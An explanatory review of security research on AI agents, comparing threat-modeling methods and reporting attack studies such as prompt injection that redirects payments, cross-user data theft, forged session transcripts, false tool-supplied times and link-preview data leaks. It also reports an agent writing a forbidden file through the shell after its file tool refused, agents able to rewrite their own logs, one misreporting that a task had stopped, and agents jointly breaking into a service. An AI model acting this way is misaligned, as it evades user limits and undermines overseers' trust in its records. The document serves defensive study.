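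STRIDE does not rank threats, so finding more of them creates another problem. The students' diagrams had 14 elements on average in the first two years, and a full analysis would have listed an average of 214 threats. At the students' pace, that analysis would have taken one person 7 to 26 working days, depending on the diagram. The teams kept their lists short by describing each kind of threat once instead of repeating it for every similar element.

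Microsoft added a scoring system called DREAD, which rates threats on factors such as possible damage and the number of people affected. Shostack thought it made guesswork look like calculation, because nobody had defined what the numbers meant.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk at the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end, though not at a faster rate. The first group also discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. When a team should consider risk may therefore depend on whether it wants a complete list of threats or the most serious ones.

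Diagrams may also be less helpful for checking an analysis than for producing one. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking the results of a STRIDE analysis. Written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram, according to a summary in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

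### Do methods designed for AI find more?

Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025 on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes MAESTRO as extending STRIDE and similar methods and dividing an agent system into seven layers. These include the underlying model, the software that runs the agent, the tools for monitoring it, and the ecosystem of other agents and services. Analysts look for threats within each layer and for attacks that pass between layers.

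Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that STRIDE needs this addition because an agent's model decides where to send data while it is running. Designers of ordinary software can usually say in advance which component will send data to which, but in an agent the boundaries that data will cross are not settled at design time.

One demonstration of MAESTRO uses TITO, a program that scans source code for threats. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in a sample agent. It also connected several weaknesses that a conventional scanner might have listed separately. A user's text could influence the model, the model could use powerful tools without a permission check, and the agent saved its conversations, so a single manipulation could affect later sessions.

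Leath and Huang illustrate the method but do not test it, because they do not count the threats that TITO missed or compare its results with an independent analysis. Huang created MAESTRO, and Leath built TITO, which covers only three of MAESTRO's seven layers. They also write that every agent with tools has critical findings, which may be true but would not help a company decide which of its agents to fix first. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) also demonstrates MAESTRO on a single system, an agent that monitors a network.

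Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *Beyond the Mandate*. They studied a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments for users, and compiled a list of 48 threats with the help of MAESTRO. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, on five configurations of the system, and it produced 124 threat descriptions. A second language model compared these with the list, and the team checked every match it proposed.

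STRIDE-GPT fully found 19 of the 48 threats and partly found another 13, for a total of 66.7 percent. Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 it missed and eventually agreed that all were valid and distinct. It did worst on accountability, where it missed four of seven threats, such as gaps in the records that would show who approved a payment. STRIDE covers such problems under repudiation, one of its six categories, so having a category for a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that an analysis will find it. Scandariato's students also had trouble with repudiation, reporting about as many false threats as real ones.

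The comparison favors MAESTRO because the team judged STRIDE against the MAESTRO list. All 124 of STRIDE-GPT's descriptions matched something on that list, which suggests the list was thorough, but a match could be partial and several descriptions could match the same threat. Aviv and colleagues ran the tool only once for each setup, so they don't know how much its results vary. They had also studied the protocol closely. Nobody appears to have given the same system to two comparable groups of analysts, one using STRIDE and the other using MAESTRO.

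Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three other methods on a real company's system, which reads customers' emails and uses language models to help write market reports. The first was a STRIDE-based framework for AI services. The second, ADMIn, focuses on attacks against data, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a tool that draws on ATLAS and other collections of known threats. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list for language-model applications, leaving out one category that did not apply.

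| OWASP category | AI services framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoned data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Excessive use of resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe handling of output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
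| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaked system instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three methods missed five of the nine categories, including supply-chain attacks and excessive agency. None had symbols for outside software libraries or similar components, so an analyst following the instructions would not have drawn the parts through which a supply-chain attack arrives. Research on prompt injection has much the same gaps.

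The study was small and covered only one system. The researchers examined only the parts that used AI, so they may have missed some threats, and they decided themselves which findings matched which OWASP category. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading a report on the results, without trying the methods themselves. They liked ThreatFinderAI best, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". A team can therefore learn something new even from an incomplete method, although experienced security staff might have known it already.

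### Threats without a category

Kohnfelder and Garg knew their six categories did not cover everything. Under the heading "Beyond the basic threats", they asked product teams to consider several other problems and to explain any they did not address. In one, an administrator opens a document from an untrusted source while using an account with full powers. In another, a product from a trusted company sends users' information back to that company without asking.

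The administrator's mistake is similar to that of an agent that reads a stranger's email with all its owner's permissions. The untrustworthy product, like a malicious agent skill, involves misplaced trust. Neither problem would have been on the checklist of people who had learned only the six STRIDE categories.

*TRACE* (2026) makes the related criticism that STRIDE's categories don't cover who is acting or whether anyone authorized the action. A payment can go through correctly, with no sign of tampering or a false identity, even though the owner never wanted it. The 1999 paper defined a threat as any unwanted event, "malicious or otherwise", so a team could include an agent's own mistakes, but most of the paper's examples involve an intruder.

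One remedy is to add categories. LINDDUN, a similar method, uses a separate set for privacy, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. But more categories mean more checks. Adding one for every element on the server side of Fabrikam's first diagram would raise the number of checks from 27 to 34. A label as general as "attacks specific to AI agents" also gives an analyst little idea of what to look for unless it comes with a more detailed list.

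A survey by Shevchenko and colleagues describes two older methods. Security Cards is a deck of 42 cards that prompts people to think about unusual attackers, motives and harms. People who use it find almost every type of threat but also report many false ones. In Persona non Grata, analysts imagine particular people who might misuse a system. This produces few false threats but tends to reveal only certain types of threat. In 2018, the Software Engineering Institute, a US research center, combined the two in a method intended to produce no false threats and overlook no real ones. At the time of the survey, it had been tried on one scenario.

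## What has checking agents against older attacks found?

Another way to find threats is to pick an older system that does much the same job as an agent and review what can go wrong with it. An agent opens files, starts programs, sends messages over a network and keeps information between sessions. Operating systems have done all of this for decades, and attackers have had that long to practice on them. Inherited attacks are those that carry over to agents because agents contain the same kinds of parts.

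### One agent, several users

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent to an operating system. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the software around the model corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and skills correspond to the programs.

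The team checked four agents that people run on their own computers for nine protections used in operating systems, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory and limiting which network addresses they can reach. The agents were OpenClaw, IronClaw (designed for security), Nanobot (designed to have little code) and NemoClaw (which runs OpenClaw in a restricted environment). None of the four kept one tool's results separate from another's, because everything went into the same text for the model to read.

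They then tried 16 attacks. In 11, the attacker had permission to message the agent, and in the other five the attacker supplied a skill. The attacker knew the agent's source code and default settings but had no direct access to the computer. Software in the host operating system recorded what each agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. For each agent, the table leaves out attacks that did not apply to it.

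| What the protection should do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control which commands and programs run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Keep users and skills apart | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protect the computer and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limit outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
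| Protect the logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks worked on every agent. One user could obtain another user's private data, and an attacker could get the agent to message someone who had never contacted it. Willis Ware's task force was already worried about malicious users in 1970. AgentDojo can't measure these attacks because each of its tests has a single, honest user.

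The attacks still relied on the model to do what the attacker asked. Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3.5, an openly available model. When they repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with other models, without adapting them, 11 worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. IronClaw's results hardly changed from model to model. They concluded that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks, which fits IronClaw's results much better than OpenClaw's.

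A cautious model is a weak substitute for a missing protection, though. In the one IronClaw attack that GPT-5.5 defeated, the model still retrieved the other user's secret and blacked out only part of it in the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro first refused the same request but complied after a simple change to the attack.

### A checklist from the textbooks

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, studied coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues had left out. They listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups ranging from file storage to timekeeping. They started with textbooks instead of the parts of an agent so that the list would include protections that agents lack completely. They then looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in agents' documentation, source code and published research.

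| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 | It works in essentially the same way |
| Weakened | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model or on a check the agent can get around |
| Missing | 65 | The team found no counterpart |
| Changed | 14 | It exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply |

To decide whether a protection was real or weakened, they used the three requirements for a reference monitor from the US Air Force's 1972 report. A rule written into the model's instructions fails all three because the model may ignore it, hostile text can override it, and nobody can verify how the model will respond.

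Most of the verdicts are based on argument rather than testing. The team tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, using a single model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and led to a more precise description of seven. The other two were weakened rather than missing. The 25 are not a random sample, because the team chose mechanisms that it could test safely and whose documentation left doubts.

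Some runs replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, which showed whether the surrounding software would block an action regardless of which model was used. Other runs used the real model. Using both kinds of run separates missing protections from a model's tendency to misbehave, whereas Pirch and colleagues' success counts combine the two.

One experiment tested writing files outside the project folder. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to do this, even in the product's most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had attacked the agent; it used the shell as another way to finish its task. In their more restrictive modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval, so the risk is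 greatest for people who turn those protections off.

Agents also pass on too much authority. All three products can start sub-agents to handle part of a task. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. A sub-agent that only needs to read a document may therefore also be able to change the user's files.

### Records, names and clocks

Each product saves a transcript of the session and reads it back when the user resumes work. All three accepted a forged entry as something the user had typed, in all eight tests of each. Anyone who can edit the saved file can therefore give the agent instructions in the user's name. Li and colleagues don't call this an exploit, because the attacker must already be able to change the user's files. But in their most permissive mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so an investigator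 can't fully trust those records. OpenAI had the same problem after the Hugging Face break-in.

A sub-agent in Codex CLI could also put a false sender name in its report, and the parent agent had no way to tell it from a real one. Claude Code and Gemini CLI prevented this. The team tested only whether the name could be faked, not whether a false name would change what the parent did. In another test, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task when the task's program was still running.

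Li and colleagues' main argument for their checklist is that existing classifications of attacks on agents have no category for time. An operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can't change, while an agent receives the date as text. A false date could make an expired security certificate look valid or lead an agent to release software during a period when changes are forbidden.

The analysis predicted that any text could set the date an agent used, but the experiments found a narrower problem. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. A false time returned by a tool fooled them in all 15 runs. An attacker would therefore need to control a tool or what it returns. A detector that looks for hidden instructions would miss this attack, because a false time contains no instruction.

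But an analyst might have found this without the checklist. Anyone using STRIDE who had drawn the clock on the diagram would have asked whether someone could fake or alter it. Li and colleagues did not try STRIDE on the same products.

Operating systems have long had a different timing problem, called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something, such as whether a file is safe to use, and acts on the answer a moment later. If an attacker changes the file in between, the check no longer protects the program.

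*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for this flaw in AgentDojo's tasks. After excluding the injections and any task that needed only one tool call, it found that in 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, the agent read something and later acted as though it had not changed. For example, an agent might find a free hour in someone's calendar, then book a meeting after another person has taken that hour. AgentDojo doesn't score this mistake.

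These are possible flaws that the researchers identified by hand, not successful attacks. Li and colleagues tested a related problem, in which an agent edits a file that someone else has just changed. Only Claude Code's own writing tool checked for newer changes. But in all 99 valid runs with a real model, the other person's work survived because the agent read the file again or added to the end of it. Nobody was trying to exploit the missing check in those runs.

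Few researchers have studied this kind of flaw in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, lists two papers on it. The second found the flaw in ten open-source agents that use web browsers.

### Confused deputies and silent leaks

Some research uses an older attack to explain prompt injection rather than to find other problems. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three agent-building toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none checked whether a particular call, such as a refund of a certain amount to a certain account, was authorized.

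In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic supplied a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain's default code carried out the request, which makes the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf.

Mellafe Zuvic assumes that prompt injection works and identifies the missing check, rather than claiming a new way in. An injection benchmark measures how often the model requests a harmful action, so a cautious model can score well even if the software would carry out any request. In a separate test of 27 models, also by Mellafe Zuvic, cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions 60.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 18.9 percent for the companies' leading models. A business that switched to a cheaper model could lose much of its protection without changing any other code.

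*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link. Hostile text in the preview can make the assistant send private information to an attacker. The paper compared this attack with the confused deputy and with server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gets a server to send network requests for them.

With a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the assistant contacted the attacker's server 423 times in 480 runs. It never did so in 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless. The setup made attacks easy because the secret was already in the text the model read and the assistant had minimal instructions.

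The 95 percent figure is a good reason not to judge an agent by its final answer alone. AgentDojo already checks what the agent did, so it could count such a leak if someone added link previews to its tests. The comparison with server-side request forgery is incomplete because that attack is especially dangerous when the server can reach private systems that the attacker can't, and Lan and colleagues measured only data going out. Li and colleagues tested access to private systems and found that a shell command could reach an internal computer under all three coding agents.

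*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains 11 real attacks on agents using five older security principles. Many of the attacks began with prompt injection. All 11 violated the principle that private information should not flow to places that aren't allowed to have it. Knowing this may help a designer choose a defense, but it doesn't help much in telling the attacks apart. Deciding which principles an attack violated also takes judgment. For an attack on ChatGPT's memory, the paper describes the system as having more privileges than it needed, but its summary table leaves that principle blank.

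### What an injection benchmark would not score

The most useful findings concern things that injection benchmarks hold fixed or leave out. The table uses AgentDojo as the example.

| Finding | Would AgentDojo score it? | Remedy from older systems |
|---|---|---|
| One user obtains another's data | No, there is only one user | Separate files and sessions for each user |
| An agent uses a second tool to get around a restriction | Only if this achieves an attacker's goal | One check that covers every tool |
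| A saved session contains a forged entry | No, it doesn't test resumed sessions | Records that the agent can't alter |
| Information changes between a check and an action | No, it doesn't test for such changes | Combine the two steps, or check again |
| A tool returns a false time | No, unless someone writes a new test | A clock that tools can't override |
| Hostile text redirects a payment | Yes, but the score won't identify the missing check | Authorize each payment separately |
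| A link preview causes a data leak | Yes, if someone adds previews to the tests | A list of permitted destinations |

Most of these findings are new only in that nobody had shown them in these products. Li and colleagues say that several well-known attacks on agents are old attacks with new names. They describe prompt injection as hostile input taking control of what a program does next, and memory poisoning as tampering with stored data.

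They also list five problems that they believe have no operating-system counterpart:

- The agent writes its own log.
- It trusts whatever it loads when it resumes.
- It has no reliable clock.
- It receives error messages as ordinary text, which can influence its next action.
- It uses tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, so an attack that wastes them also costs money.

Some of these look less new than others. The team's own comparison lists forging logs and interfering with clocks as classical threats. Tymshare sold computer time long before companies sold tokens, so a runaway program could presumably have cost its customers money too. Error messages that change an agent's plans are harder to match with an older problem, but are closely related to prompt injection.

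### Which remedies still work?

Isolation and network controls transfer to agents most easily. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five attacks on the computer and the agent's own files succeeded. The other three agents had sandboxes and stopped 13 of 15 such attacks. Small mistakes let the other two succeed, one against IronClaw and one against NemoClaw.

Lan and colleagues tested several defenses in 30 runs each. A warning in the assistant's instructions reduced leaks from 100 to 67 percent of runs, and marking web content as untrusted made no difference. A list of permitted internet addresses stopped every leak, although the model tried to send the data each time. An attacker could still send data through a permitted address, as the ForcedLeak researchers did.

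Some of the team's other results are hard to interpret. When the team used a filter that blocked random-looking data, the model never tried to leak anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the filter led the model to avoid producing such data. But the filter acts only after the model has chosen what to send, so it is unclear how the model could have known about it.

Authorization carries over well to agents when the rules are simple. Mellafe Zuvic's system, ScopeGate, checks each call against an operator's rules, such as a list of approved recipients, and rejects anything the rules don't cover. It also requires an identifier that helps prevent accidental repeats. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized requests from an attacking model that could see why its earlier requests had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in the main comparison.

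A list of approved recipients doesn't fully solve the confused-deputy problem. If a company has approved two suppliers, hostile text could still make the agent pay the wrong one. Hardy's tokens were stricter because each one covered a particular file. An equivalent permission for payments would cover one supplier and one bill.

Deciding what an agent should be allowed to do is also difficult. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, which mostly do a fixed set of things and can request suitable permissions in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, which someone or something has to turn into exact permissions, and the task may change as the agent works.

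Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, tried to automate this. They started from a 1975 paper in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that programs should have only the permissions they need and that a system should check every access. Their design, AgentSandbox, gives each task a temporary agent with as little personal data as possible. AgentSandbox learns what data to share from how well earlier tasks went, while a separate filter applies fixed rules.

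Mellafe Zuvic would reject the learned part, because ScopeGate's rules must never come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise the same hostile text could corrupt both the request and the rule meant to stop it. Both designs aim to give an agent only the permissions it needs, but they differ on who should decide what it needs.

Remedies for timing flaws have transferred less well. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into single operations, which cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds in a simulated Slack workspace. Finding the risky pairs was much harder, with their automatic detector catching 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the plans their own agent produced.

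Lilienthal and Hong report that all their measures together reduced vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 percent. These figures probably understate the problem. They had found 55 vulnerable plans among the 66 tasks by hand, and a detector that catches 14 percent of those would find about eight, or 12 percent of the 66. The reported figures therefore seem to include only the flaws that the detector flagged.

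Language models have no reliable equivalent of an important protection in modern processors, which can mark parts of memory as data and refuse to run them as code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares relying on a model for security to building memory protection on a hardware switch that works only some of the time.

An operating system can limit the damage, but an agent's request to open a file looks the same whether it came from the user or from a web page. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an extra layer that tracks who may act on whose behalf and what text may reach the model, while the operating system continues to control files and devices.

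### The case for and against looking backward

Old attacks usually have defenses that people have already tried. A list from outside AI research can also draw attention to parts of an agent that researchers have neglected, as it did with saved sessions and clocks. Pirch and colleagues found that each of the four agents they studied had only some of the usual protections, so developers could improve security by combining existing ones.

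A list of past attacks would probably not have predicted how OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, because it includes only attacks that have already happened. A list of protections might have done better, because it could have led someone to ask whether isolated agents could exchange messages or use another service to reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly concludes from the incident that the controls around an agent must withstand attacks by the agent itself, just as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

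A protection missing from an agent isn't always a vulnerability. The 65 missing mechanisms that Li and colleagues list include limits on authority, but also crash reports and a debugger. Even if all of them mattered, some would matter far more than others, but each counts once, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the products are.

Comparing agents to older systems can mislead when a model interprets language. Two teams started from operating systems but matched the parts differently. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the text it reads to memory, so they treat the mixing of users' and tools' text as a central flaw. Li and colleagues compare both the model and the text to the processor and leave them outside their checklist, so they take the mixing as given and study the software around the model.

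Researchers' choice of which older system to compare agents with also excludes threats, just as any threat model does. Pirch and colleagues left out attacks on an agent's web-based control page because web security research already covers them. But one of the best-known flaws in OpenClaw was a web flaw that leaked its access token. For an agent that makes payments, the history of cash machines might be more useful than an operating-system textbook, since it would direct attention to dishonest staff, clerical errors and disputes with customers.

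No published study appears to have systematically compared checking agents against older attacks with other ways of finding threats. Aviv and colleagues compared STRIDE with MAESTRO, but neither method starts from older attacks. They also considered two versions of STRIDE for AI and found no public materials that would let them reproduce the analyses. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) tested agents against both traditional software attacks and AI-specific attacks, but its purpose was to compare ways of building agents.

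A fair comparison would give the same agent to similar groups of analysts, with only one group using a list of older attacks or protections. Pirch et al. and Li et al. both plan to release their test materials, which that group could use as a starting point.
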